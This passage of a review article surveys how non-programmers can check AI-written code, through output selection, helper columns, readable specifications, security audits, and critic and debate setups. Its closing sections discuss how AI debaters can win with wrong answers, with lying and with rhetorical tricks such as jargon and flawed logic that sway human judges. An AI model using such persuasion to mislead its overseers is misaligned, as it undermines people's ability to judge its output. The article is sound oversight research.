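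People may also be too sure of a result. In experiments reported in *Spreadsheet Guardian* (2016), participants modified spreadsheets with or without a tool that helps protect spreadsheets from errors. Many of those without the tool were very sure their spreadsheets were correct, although most were wrong. Those who used it judged their work more realistically.

### Choosing between outputs

Instead of leaving users to find a revealing case in their own data, a system can look for one. Suppose a shop owner asks for "customers who bought in March and April". One program might find customers who bought in both months and another those who bought in either. With thousands of customers, both lists might look reasonable. The system can run the programs on a tiny invented table instead:

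| Customer | Bought in March | Bought in April |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | Yes | No |
| Ben | No | Yes |
| Carla | Yes | Yes |

The "both months" program returns only Carla, while the "either month" program returns all three. The owner picks the right list without seeing any code, and that choice is evidence against the other program. A table in which everyone bought in both months would be useless because both programs would return the same list.

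Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, built such a system for SQL queries. It generates large random tables, keeps the one whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most, and deletes rows until a person can work through what remains. People make mistakes, so the system lowers the probability of a program that conflicts with an answer instead of discarding it:

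P(program | answer) ∝ P(program) × P(answer | program)

Suppose the model initially gives "either month" a probability of 70% and "both months" 30%. Zhong and colleagues began by assuming that people answer correctly 70% of the time and otherwise pick an option at random. With the two lists and "none of the above" as options, the owner then has an 80% chance of choosing the right list and a 10% chance of choosing the wrong one. If the owner chooses Carla alone, the probability of "both months" becomes

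0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 77%

A second answer that favours "both months" would raise it to about 96%. This assumes that mistakes are independent, but an owner who misunderstood the first question might well misunderstand the second.

The researchers tested the system with 11 university students who had no experience with SQL and were not computer science students. They covered 240 questions from Spider, a public set of database questions with SQL answers written by experts. OpenAI's Codex model supplied up to 16 candidate programs for each question. Two or three students usually worked on each one, and they saw tables of about eight rows on average. The results show how often each method arrived at the right program:

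| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex's first choice | 78% | 65% | 43% | 36% | 59% |
| Students choosing outputs | 83% | 80% | 73% | 47% | 75% |
| Spider's experts | 93% | 78% | 63% | 50% | 75% |
| Right program among the candidates | 91% | 91% | 92% | 69% | 88% |

The students matched the experts overall, although individual answers were right only 72% of the time. Combining answers from several people with the model's own estimates made up for many mistakes. A single user checking a program for personal use would not have other people's answers to combine.

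The comparison with experts also makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The experts wrote their queries without suggestions from a model. Two of the researchers set the standard for correctness by answering questions in their own interface, and as a result corrected 61 of the experts' 240 queries. Spider's corresponding author endorsed the corrections, but another method of review might have found different errors. The study is still strong evidence that people can help select a program they could not read.

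The method can only select a program from the list, and for 12% of the questions, every program on the list was wrong. In the shop example, both programs might count refunded orders as purchases. A refund would then never make their results differ, so nothing would lead the system to include one in the table. If one appeared by chance, the owner could choose "none of the above", but only if they noticed the refund.

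The user may also be unable to tell which output is right. Some questions required students to do difficult arithmetic, such as averaging eight nine-digit numbers. Others were ambiguous or had no answer. One asked which recording company was founded earliest, but the table gave only the years orchestras were founded. Some invented tables also contradicted common sense, for example by giving people ages that did not match their birthdays.

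Tests have similar limits. A test pairs an input with the output it should produce, and a user who approves the pair has checked only that case. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, point out that the results of data analysis are often statistical and hard to judge from examples. The sales manager can't check the forecast this way, because nobody can look at 27 weeks of sales and say what a random forest should predict for week 28.

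### Helper columns that show intermediate results

When the final output is hard to judge, smaller intermediate results may be easier to check. ColDeco, an Excel tool described in *COLDECO* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023), splits a calculation into helper columns beside the user's data. For example, a program that builds people's initials may leave the cell empty for anyone without a middle name. The helper columns show that the program found the first letters of the other names but failed on the middle one.

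ColDeco also groups rows that the program treats alike and shows one row from each group. In this example, one group has middle names and the other does not, so the user sees the failure without scrolling through the table. The user must judge whether each sample row and intermediate value is right. *Co-audit* (2023) adds that users could repair a faulty helper column by typing a few correct values and letting the software infer the rule.

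Ferdowsi and colleagues asked 24 people to judge four programs, with up to seven minutes for each. Two programs were correct, and two had bugs that affected a small number of rows. All participants had some experience with spreadsheet formulas, and 18 were at least moderately experienced programmers.

Participants judged the correct programs accurately in 43 of 48 attempts. Of the 48 attempts on faulty programs, 20 were right, 12 were wrong and 16 ran out of time. The false approval rate among finished attempts was at most 12 in 32, or about 38%. It would be lower if some people rejected a program but gave the wrong cause. The researchers tentatively conclude that users could diagnose programs correctly without the time limit. That seems plausible for some of the unfinished attempts, but more time might not have helped people who had already answered wrongly.

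Every participant had the sample rows and a plain-language description, and the study compared versions with and without helper columns. The columns brought no significant improvement. For one faulty program, which was supposed to mark popular or highly rated television shows, 2 of 12 people correctly diagnosed the bug with helper columns, compared with 7 of 12 without them. The bug was in the last of a chain of conditions, and users had to expand the calculation four times to reach it. Participants still rated the columns about 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness.

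The sample rows can miss errors because ColDeco groups values by simple properties, such as whether they are empty, true or positive. A price rounded to the wrong digit is still positive, so its row may be grouped with a correct one and never appear as the sample.

### Restating the request as steps

The system by Liu and colleagues shows the result and a list of steps that restate the program in plain language. Fixed rules generate the steps from the code, so the steps don't depend on a language model's account of what it wrote. Unlike IntelliExplain's restated questions, the steps are also meant to work as a new request that the user can edit and run. The user has to judge both the result and whether the steps describe the right calculation.

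In one task, participants had to find how many Super Bowls the city of New Orleans had won. One participant's program counted the games played in New Orleans. The result was a single number, which someone who doesn't follow American football would struggle to check. But the first step read "select rows where column Host City is New Orleans", and the participant changed it to select games won by the New Orleans Saints.

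The study compared these steps with an interface that asked people to break down the task themselves and specify the kind of answer they expected. Each version had 12 users, and 14 of the 24 were at least moderately experienced programmers. Everyone completed all three tasks, and the two groups did not differ significantly in time or number of attempts. The users who saw the steps gained more confidence and a greater sense of control.

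This is weak evidence about how well people check programs. Participants decided for themselves when they had finished. The researchers accepted results based on a slight misreading of the task and did not measure how often people approved a wrong program, so it is unclear whether the extra confidence was justified.

When the researchers ran the restated steps as a new request, they got the same output only about 85% of the time. In roughly one case in seven, a user could approve the steps, run them unchanged and get a different result.

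### Verifiable literate programs

Yuan and colleagues try to make the whole program readable. Their system translates Python into restricted English, mostly by fixed rules, and uses a model to word the parts that would otherwise be obscure. A typical line reads "Normalize input_values with scale = 2.0 then return to normalized". This is easier to read than Python, but the reader still has to know what normalising does.

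Users do not have to read all of the English. A model compares it with the original request and highlights lines that may not match, with a question about each, such as whether the program should drop incomplete records. Users can accept a suggested change, keep the line or explain what they want. Answering specific questions about their own intentions is easier than searching a long text for anything that might be wrong.

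The researchers studied about 400 bugs in programs by DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 to see how many could be found by reading an English version of the program. For both models, slightly more than 80% were visible. Almost half of the visible bugs arose where the request left something unspecified and the model made a plausible choice. Most of the hidden bugs concerned how Python's libraries work.

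This puts the chance that an error is visible, the first factor in the formula for supervision, at about 0.8. But experienced programmers decided what counted as visible, and a lay reader may miss an error that is obvious to a programmer.

With feedback, the share of programs that passed all their tests rose from 29–73%, depending on the model and benchmark, to 65–94%. The users were simulated by a language model that had access to a correct solution but could respond only through the interface. The results therefore show how well the questions work for someone who always knows the right answer.

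The study with real people had eight participants, four of them with little programming experience. Each attempted two tasks with each of four systems, for a total of 16 attempts per system. Their success rate with the restricted English fell between the rates that simulated users achieved with two models. This suggests that the simulation was not greatly overoptimistic, although a single attempt changes the participants' rate by about six percentage points. The initial program was wrong in every task, so the study does not show how often people would break a working program by accepting a mistaken suggestion.

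### Formal statements of intent

Once a user has approved an exact statement of what a program should do, software can check the program against it. Yuan and colleagues' system does this for some properties by searching, up to a set limit, for inputs that make the program violate them. For example, a sorting program should return a list that is in order and contains the same items as the original. The system can check this without the user having to follow the sorting method.

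The user must still judge whether the statement is complete. If it required only that the returned list be in order, a program that always returned an empty list would pass. Users can overlook a missing rule here as easily as a missing condition in a planner's domain model.

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to Ansible, a language for configuring remote computers. Its system, Astrogator, expresses the user's request in a formal language designed to resemble English. The user confirms that this version matches what they want, and the system then checks whether the generated program satisfies it.

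On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. In the earlier notation, t is 0.83 and f is at most 0.08, so the check reduces the odds that an accepted program is wrong by a factor of about ten. These figures measure the automatic checker assuming the formal statement is right, not whether people without training can tell when that statement is wrong.

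Councilman and colleagues describe the remaining gap using the set U of programs the user would accept and the set S of programs that satisfy the formal statement. Even a faithful statement usually leaves something out, so S contains all of U and some other programs. For instance, "create a file at /some/path" does not specify the file's owner or contents, so a program can satisfy it and still give the file to the wrong person.

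The check is most useful for errors the user would not think to test for. In one of the Ansible tasks, some generated programs searched for a setting by the start of its name, so a program meant to change "key" could also overwrite "keys". A user who then looked up only "key" would see the right value and miss the error.

### Properties that no ordinary run shows

Security is the most important property that ordinary use doesn't reveal. Suppose a shop's website lets Anna log in and see her invoices. Her test succeeds and the page looks the same whether or not someone else can open those invoices by changing a number in the web address. Anna has no reason to try that herself.

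*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examined real applications built almost entirely by AI. The researchers collected 9,041 open-source projects made with Claude Code or Lovable, a platform for building applications by prompting. Nearly all were web applications, and 984 of these were publicly available online. The researchers randomly selected 200 of those and had four combinations of AI agents and auditing tools inspect each one for security flaws. They then removed duplicate reports, tested whether attackers could exploit the flaws and reviewed the remaining cases themselves.

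The researchers found 1,186 vulnerabilities in the 200 applications, an average of about six each, and 91% of the applications had at least one. They rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities as critical or high in severity. Many involved broken access control, which is Anna's problem. One healthcare platform exposed a large volume of customer information this way.

A non-expert could help prevent some of these flaws if the system asked the right question. For example, anyone running a shop can say whether Ben should be able to open Anna's invoice. But a system that only looks for disagreements between candidate programs would not ask this if they all had the same flaw. It would need a separate list of security cases to try.

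The study does not show that inexperienced makers caused the vulnerabilities. Deng and colleagues selected projects in which AI had made the first contribution, at least 90% of the later changes and at least 90% of the code, so a project by a professional who left all the programming to Claude Code could qualify as well as one by a beginner. The sample also excluded projects with little documentation or fewer than ten recorded changes, which may have removed many beginners' experiments. The study had no comparison group of similar applications written by people, so it also cannot show how much of the problem is due to AI.

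The study shows that many people publish AI-built applications with serious flaws. The researchers also found that the most effective ways to reduce vulnerabilities were asking the agent for production-ready software and using an agent set up with security in mind, though neither eliminated them. A lay user can easily ask for production-ready software, but the application will look much the same whether or not the agent has carried out the request well.

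## How much programming knowledge helps

Some people who missed errors in the experiments so far knew how to program. For example, five data scientists read the notebook in Ma and colleagues' study without pointing out that its code skipped a step described in its text. Lay users may therefore fail partly because they lack technical knowledge and partly because checking someone else's work is hard for anyone. If lack of knowledge is the main obstacle, a short course or an expert reviewer might remove it. If not, an expert's approval may also be weak evidence that a program works.

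### What one course changes

A single programming course seems to make people much better at telling a model what they want. Feldman and Anderson (2024), in *Non-Expert Programmers in the Generative AI Future*, recruited 67 undergraduates who had never learned to program and gave each four small Python problems. The students saw example inputs with the correct outputs and described in English what the program should do. Codex, an early OpenAI model, turned each description into code. The study's software then ran the code on the examples and showed which ones failed, and students could revise their descriptions as often as they liked.

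The design came from Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, who had tested 120 students with one introductory course behind them. Both studies used the same model, and Feldman and Anderson took their problems from the earlier one:

| | No programming | One course |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems solved, out of four | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Descriptions submitted per problem | 3.5 | 2.75 |
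| How often a description produced correct code when rerun | 9% | 26% |
| The same, for descriptions that had worked in the study | 42% | 62% |

The non-programmers were persistent. One submitted 90 descriptions and solved two problems. Many had trouble with wording, and some were surprised that the model treated everyday synonyms differently. "Group" and "set", for example, can mean the same thing in conversation but not in programming. The non-programmers did better than the beginners on only one of the 24 problems, counting the "&" symbols in a list, which ordinary English describes exactly.

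These results don't measure how well non-programmers detect errors, because the software judged the code for them. Nguyen and colleagues say they chose this design because a student who wrongly accepts faulty code moves on, leaving no revised description to study. The software showed students every failed example, which left them only the later steps in the formula for supervision, and the non-programmers still solved only about a third of the problems.

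The gap is probably smaller today, since current models handle loose wording far better than Codex did. The course may not explain the whole gap, because students who choose a programming course may differ from those who don't, and the beginners worked remotely while the non-programmers worked in a classroom.

### Beginners reading a model's code

A first course does not teach people to read a model's code reliably. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested 32 students who had completed one introductory course in Python. Each student worked through five tasks, for a total of 160. A task had two main parts:

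1. The student read a description of what a function should do and predicted the right output for three inputs.
2. The student read a function written by Code Llama, a model from Meta, and predicted what it would actually return for the same three inputs.

One function was supposed to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list. Given "cat" and "dog", it should return "god" and "tac". A faulty version reversed the words again after sorting, so it would return "dog" and "cat". A student who understood the code would give different answers in the two parts.

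Students predicted all three outputs correctly in 59% of tasks when working from the description, but in only 32.5% when working from the code. Misunderstanding the problem explains some of the failures, but not most of them. Students still failed on the code in 55 of the 95 tasks where they had understood the description.

The 32.5% measures how well students predicted three exact outputs, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong. Students never had to say whether a function was right or wrong, so the figure is not a detection rate. Half of the students (16) reported cases where they thought the code was wrong but couldn't work out what it would return, and ten of them identified exactly where the code departed from the description.

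The most common obstacle was unfamiliar Python. Eighteen students mentioned features they had not learned, such as the notation `[::-1]`, which reverses a word, and 13 mentioned library functions they did not know. Seven had trouble with more basic ideas. One saw a function call itself, which is a standard technique, and concluded that it would cause an error. Code Llama tended to write the compact code that experienced programmers prefer, while introductory courses teach longer forms. A model could easily write in the simpler style if it were given information about its readers.

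Simpler code might not stop students from assuming that the code worked, which was the other main problem. The researchers had told them that the code might contain bugs and that the point of the study was to find them, but 29 of the 32 students gave the same answer in both parts at least once when the code would have returned something else. They seem to have predicted what the function was meant to do instead of following what it did. Students also predicted outputs less accurately when the function was faulty, which fits this explanation.

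Students do much better when they are measured on whether they eventually reach a solution. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), 917 students worked with a model whose code sometimes contained small bugs inserted by the researchers. About 90% of the 2,636 sessions ended in success. But a session could include several exchanges with the model, so a student could miss a bug at first and still succeed. This result is therefore compatible with the earlier one, which measured whether students could read a function correctly.

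### What people say about their own checking

In Fawzy and colleagues' survey, the 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals were similarly aware of AI's mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) found high awareness among the wider public, in a representative survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Many respondents said they checked the output, for example by comparing it with other sources online. People can check a historical fact this way, but they can't use other websites to confirm that a program written for one shop calculates its refunds correctly.

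The three groups in Fawzy and colleagues' survey differed in how often they checked code, but they gave similar answers about running code without checking it and trusting code they did not fully understand. The typical respondent in each group also agreed with the statement "I test or review AI-generated code carefully before using it". But they could mean very different things by this, since a non-developer may click through the application while a professional reads the code.

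The groups differed more clearly when something went wrong. Non-developers re-prompted more often and were more likely than professionals to say they sometimes gave up debugging because they could not understand the code. On a five-point scale, the median answer about giving up was 4 for non-developers, 3 for novices and 2 for professionals.

Practice may matter more than job title. Job title no longer predicted how people checked or debugged after the researchers controlled for how much people coded with and without AI. Each step up the scale for weekly hours of coding without AI was associated with about 15% higher odds of checking more often. This does not prove that practice makes people careful, because careful people may prefer to write more of their own code. Practice and job title are also hard to separate, since nearly half of the non-developers never coded without AI.

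Experience doesn't guarantee careful checking. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people who use AI-written code, those with more years of experience said they read the code more carefully, but the correlation was weak (0.27). Only a quarter of respondents said they read every line thoroughly before running it. Almost all respondents (99%) had accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug.

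All of these findings rest on self-reports, and people can report only the bugs they discovered. Someone who never finds the bug in their shop's refund system will truthfully report no problem, so surveys may understate how often the least experienced users accept faulty code.

### Programmers judging assertions

Experiments with programmers show that being able to read code leaves much of the problem unsolved. In Kaufman's study, 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, judged AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what should be true when a program has run. For each assertion, participants saw a working function with its documentation and decided whether the assertion described the function correctly.

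Participants were right about 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, so t is 0.74 and f is 0.51 in the notation used for the false approval rate. Half of the assertions were wrong, so about 41% of those that participants approved would still have been wrong, which is only somewhat better than the 50% that would result from approving everything.

One function returned the items two lists had in common, listing each once. An incorrect assertion about it required duplicates from the first list to be kept, so for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it required two 1s instead of one. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct one approved it.

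Participants' confidence did not help identify their mistakes. It averaged about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was right or wrong and whether or not they judged it correctly. The time they took was more informative, as participants who caught an incorrect assertion spent 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who approved one.

Some of the assertions came with a plain-language comment, which could be exact, too strict, incomplete, or both too strict and incomplete. Even exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no comment. Accuracy was lowest with incomplete comments, which left out something the assertion required. Participants were right 54% of the time with an incomplete comment and 63% of the time with none. That difference was not statistically significant, but the difference between incomplete and exact comments was. Incomplete comments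 also raised average confidence from 3.99 to 4.25. These results came from programmers, who, unlike most lay users, could compare the comment with the code beside it.

Kaufman found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python, practice in writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. But everyone in the study could read Python, and most had at least a year of experience, so the results cannot show how much some programming knowledge helps compared with none.

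Accuracy seemed to depend on how people checked. Ten other programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. They did well when they could match each part of an assertion to a part of the documentation. In 12 of the 50 judgements they relied at least partly on a feeling that the assertion looked right or wrong, and seven of those 12 were mistaken.

### Silent defects that pass the checks

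*Looks Fine to Me* reports an experiment closer to ordinary work than small, isolated puzzles such as assertions. In it, 36 people each used a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks, and a comment explained the fault. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the list of requirements. They were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

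Participants readily identified the visible failures. They had to pass the checks before handing over their work, so they could hardly ignore them, and a detection rate for these tasks would mean little. They fixed the silent defects in only 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The rate rose with their self-rated skill in Python:

| Skill in Python | People | Silent defects fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
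| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

This is some of the best evidence that programming knowledge helps, because people at all three levels worked on the same set of tasks. But the figures for the lowest and highest levels come from very few people. The beginners fixed two defects in total, and their figure also depended on luck, because each person saw only two of the six silent defects, which varied greatly in difficulty. The beginners could write simple scripts, so they knew more than most lay users. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that frequent use of such tools does not replace programming knowledge.

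Even the advanced programmers missed more than four in ten. Lack of effort was not the main reason. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the automatic checks, but it often could not have revealed the defect:

- In 23 tasks, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.
- In 40 tasks, participants tested something related to the requirements, and in 35 of these they produced evidence of the defect.
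- In five of those 35 tasks, they had the evidence in front of them and did not realise what it meant.

Participants overlooked the defect in roughly 55% of the tasks. They noticed it in about 32 tasks and fixed it in 28 of those. Their main difficulty was thinking of a test that would expose the defect.

Finding a defect may not always require programming knowledge. In the billing task, the agent's program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who keeps accounts could enter a £50 charge and a £50 refund and expect a balance of zero. Participants caught this defect in 9 of 12 attempts. In another task, the program combined overlapping bookings for a room, but it also combined back-to-back classes, such as one ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00. Only 1 of 12 participants caught that defect. A person who books rooms for a living might think of this case sooner than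 a programmer would, if the interface made it easy to try.

Participants were usually confident when they were wrong, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. Less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. As in Kaufman's study, time spent distinguished success from failure better than confidence did. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. But fixing a defect takes time, so more careful reading explains at most part of the difference.

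After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, a gain about as large as the gap between beginners and intermediate programmers. They checked no more often than before, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since no comparison group did the second half without feedback. Lay users seldom get such feedback, because a silent defect may never be discovered.

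A visible failure may also make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 results came from only six people, so they are weak evidence at best. If the pattern holds up, it is another reason to expect people to miss a larger share of errors as models improve.

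### Knowing the program as well as the language

Programmers also seem to be better at checking code they wrote themselves. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and developers program one task alone and another with a language model. The researchers then planted errors in each participant's programs, such as changing a plus to a minus, and asked the participant to find them.

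On average, participants found 11% more errors in code they had written alone than in code they had written with the model, and finished 20% faster. Because each person worked under both conditions, general programming skill cannot explain these differences. People who write a program learn why each part is there, which gives them something to check the code against. Participants who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood the resulting code significantly less well.

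Lay users nearly always have to check a program they did not write. A professional who lets an agent write everything moves towards the same position, so the advantage of expertise may shrink as experts delegate more, even if they forget nothing about programming.

### The same output for lay users and experts

The differences between these rates don't show how much expertise helps, because the rates measure different things. Programmers rejected 49% of incorrect assertions in one experiment, where they judged single lines of code, and fixed 39% of silent defects in another, where they completed a program with an agent. The beginners' 32.5% in the study by Zi and colleagues is how often students predicted three outputs correctly.

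To compare lay users with experts properly, a study must have both groups judge the same output. Virk and Liu tested only non-programmers, and the experiments with programmers included no lay users. The closest substitutes are studies of mixed groups. In Siu and colleagues' experiment with sets of rules, for example, people familiar with formal methods scored higher.

A very small example from software shows why the kind of error matters. In a pretest for *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), one programmer and two clinical psychologists read the same specification for a piece of software. The researchers asked them to identify any problems, without mentioning that they had planted three:

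| Planted problem | Programmer | Psychologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A way for attackers to send their own commands to the database | Found it | Neither commented on it |
| A contradiction between processing data immediately and in batches | Raised a related concern | Neither found it |
| Surveillance of users, with a hidden way to opt out | Raised a concern about the design | Both raised concerns, and one described the whole scheme |

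The programmer was the only one to find the security flaw, while a psychologist gave the fullest account of the ethical problem. Three people are too few to establish a rate, but the pattern is plausible. An experiment that planted only technical errors would have made the programmer look like the better supervisor overall.

No large experiment seems to have given non-programmers and professional developers the same AI-written software to check. Such an experiment would need to include correct programs as well as faulty ones, since experts might simply reject more of everything. It would also need some errors that people could spot by knowing the subject, such as the refund that wasn't subtracted, and others that they could find only by reading the code. Finally, it would have to show some participants the code and others only a description, because experts who can't see the code lose much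 of their advantage.

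## Giving the non-expert a second model as critic or debater

A user who can't check a program can ask another model for help. There are three main ways to arrange this:

- In critique, a second model reads the output and lists possible faults, and the user decides which of them are real.
- In debate, two models defend opposing answers to a question, such as whether a forecast is sound. Each replies to the other's arguments, often for three rounds, and the user then chooses an answer.
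- In delegation, another model or a panel of models judges the output, and the user sees only the verdict.

With critique or debate, the user still makes the decision but has specific claims to check instead of an open-ended search for problems. This could help most with omissions, because a critic can point out what a description leaves out. For example, a critic might object that 27 weeks of sales cover only about half a year, so the forecasting program can't have learned what happens in the other half. The sales manager can confirm this with a calendar. But if the critic objects that a random forest is too complex for so little data, the manager can't tell whether that is true.

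### Critics for summaries and code

In an early test of critique, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked labellers to find flaws in summaries of stories and articles while they had access to the source text. Some worked alone, and others also saw up to eight criticisms written by a model. Some of the summaries contained a hard-to-detect flaw that another labeller had planted. People found these planted flaws 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's criticisms.

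With help, people submitted more criticisms, and about the same share were valid (71%, compared with 73% without help). The number of invalid criticisms therefore rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. These figures come only from summaries with a planted flaw, so they don't show how often a critic would persuade people to reject a good summary.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested model-written critiques of code. The human reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python, who could run each program and typically spent about 50 minutes on it. ChatGPT and a specially trained critic, CriticGPT, both caught substantially more planted bugs than reviewers working alone. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

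Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than reviewers without help. Their reviews also included fewer invented or trivial faults than CriticGPT's own, though more than those of unaided reviewers. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments, which probably explains part of the improvement over CriticGPT alone. A lay user may not know which comments to delete.

### Debates about stories the judge had not read

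Two founding experiments on debate used questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could read the story, but the judges saw only the arguments and short quotations that software had checked against the text. In comparison sessions, a single adviser defended an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, 12 of them from a university debate team, to act as both judges and debaters. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, hired 30 annotators, trained them and kept 21. The judges chose the right answer this often:

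| Help given to the judge | Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Not measured | Not measured | 60% |
| One adviser | 74% | 80% | 78% |
| Debate | 84% | 78% | 88% |

Debate with GPT-4 worked no better than a single adviser in 2023, partly because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Skilled human advisers, by contrast, fooled the judge 40% of the time when they defended the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. This is encouraging for debate, since models are becoming more persuasive, but the judges in that comparison were models rather than people.

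### Lacking information and lacking knowledge

The judges in the story debates could have answered most of the questions if they had been allowed to read the story, and a good quotation gave them the part they needed. Khan and colleagues point out that without checked quotations, the dishonest debater could make up a different story.

Quoting code to a lay judge may not give them the knowledge they lack to evaluate it. One program in the study by McAleese and colleagues was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether the file's full address started with those characters. Quoting that line would prove that the program contains a check, which might even reassure someone who can't see the flaw in it.

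CriticGPT wrote that users could get around the check that a file's address starts with "/safedir" by using a similarly named folder or "symlinks", which are files that point to other locations. A lay user could understand the problem with folder names from an example, since the address of a file in "/safedir-old" also starts with "/safedir". The problem with symlinks is harder to judge without knowing how a computer follows them. So a critic can sometimes make up for a user's lack of knowledge by giving an example the user can check.

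Even experts have trouble judging criticisms outside their own specialism. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists rated criticisms of research papers, many of them written by AI. One rater, who was not an expert in the analysis procedure in question, accepted three of Gemini 3.0's criticisms of the same paper, commenting that each "seems reasonable". Lay users often have no better grounds for accepting a criticism of a program.

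### Debates about health and science

Newer studies put judges in a position closer to a lay user's. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, such as that cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views of the disease and half were sceptical. Both debaters were GPT-4o and could cite reference sources, so the judges lacked medical knowledge and also had less information than the debaters.

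Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested a gap in knowledge more directly. Their experiments involved 507 people and covered ten little-known developments in science and technology. There was no hidden text, and the debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to three turns of 100 words. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Judges in both studies answered before and after the session:

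| Study | Before → after debate | Before → after one adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |

Debate helped in both studies and a single adviser did not. But 58% correct after the debate is a low score when there are only two possible answers. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people were right, and guessing would produce a result at least that far from half about one time in six. The debate group also started ten points below the group with one adviser, which makes its improvement look larger. The two groups' final scores differed by nine points, which could easily be due to chance.

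These scores are far below the 84% to 88% in the best story debates. The kind of gap may not fully explain the difference, since Khan and colleagues' judges had weeks of practice, while Carro and colleagues' participants each judged one debate. Still, the newer studies are better evidence about ordinary people and technical subjects, and they suggest a modest benefit. None of these debates was about code, where lay judges might do worse.

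When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' answers and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Individual judges' confidence was also informative, unlike in Kaufman's study of programmers. Judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after the debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements met that threshold. These results might help a company that collects ratings from many people. A single user could at least treat doubt after a debate as a reason not to rely on the output.

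### Persuasive wrong answers

The main objection to debate is that a persuasive debater can win with a wrong answer. This risk is serious when a single adviser argues unopposed. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges with a single adviser ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser defended the true answer, but in only 37% when the adviser defended the false one. About half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up after hearing an adviser argue against it.

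Adding a second model to argue the other side reduces the risk that an adviser will talk someone out of a right answer. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with one adviser, compared with 9% of debates.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks can win a debate. They had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story they had not read. Two models accused different suspects, one of whom was guilty. In most of the debates, the researchers had one model use a trick, such as technical jargon, flawed logic or a longer argument, but did not let it invent facts.

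The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had changed the verdict of at least one model, so a typical attempt might have less effect. But the tricks were not tailored to individual judges, and a model trained to win might find better ones.

Only 30% of participants could tell which side was using a trick. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Warning judges about specific tricks may therefore help, although people who notice them may simply be better judges.

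Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This suggests a large effect of speaking order, though some of the difference could come from the stories, because there were only four and the honest side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. An interface could easily guard against an order effect by varying the order between judges, but this wouldn't help someone who judges alone.

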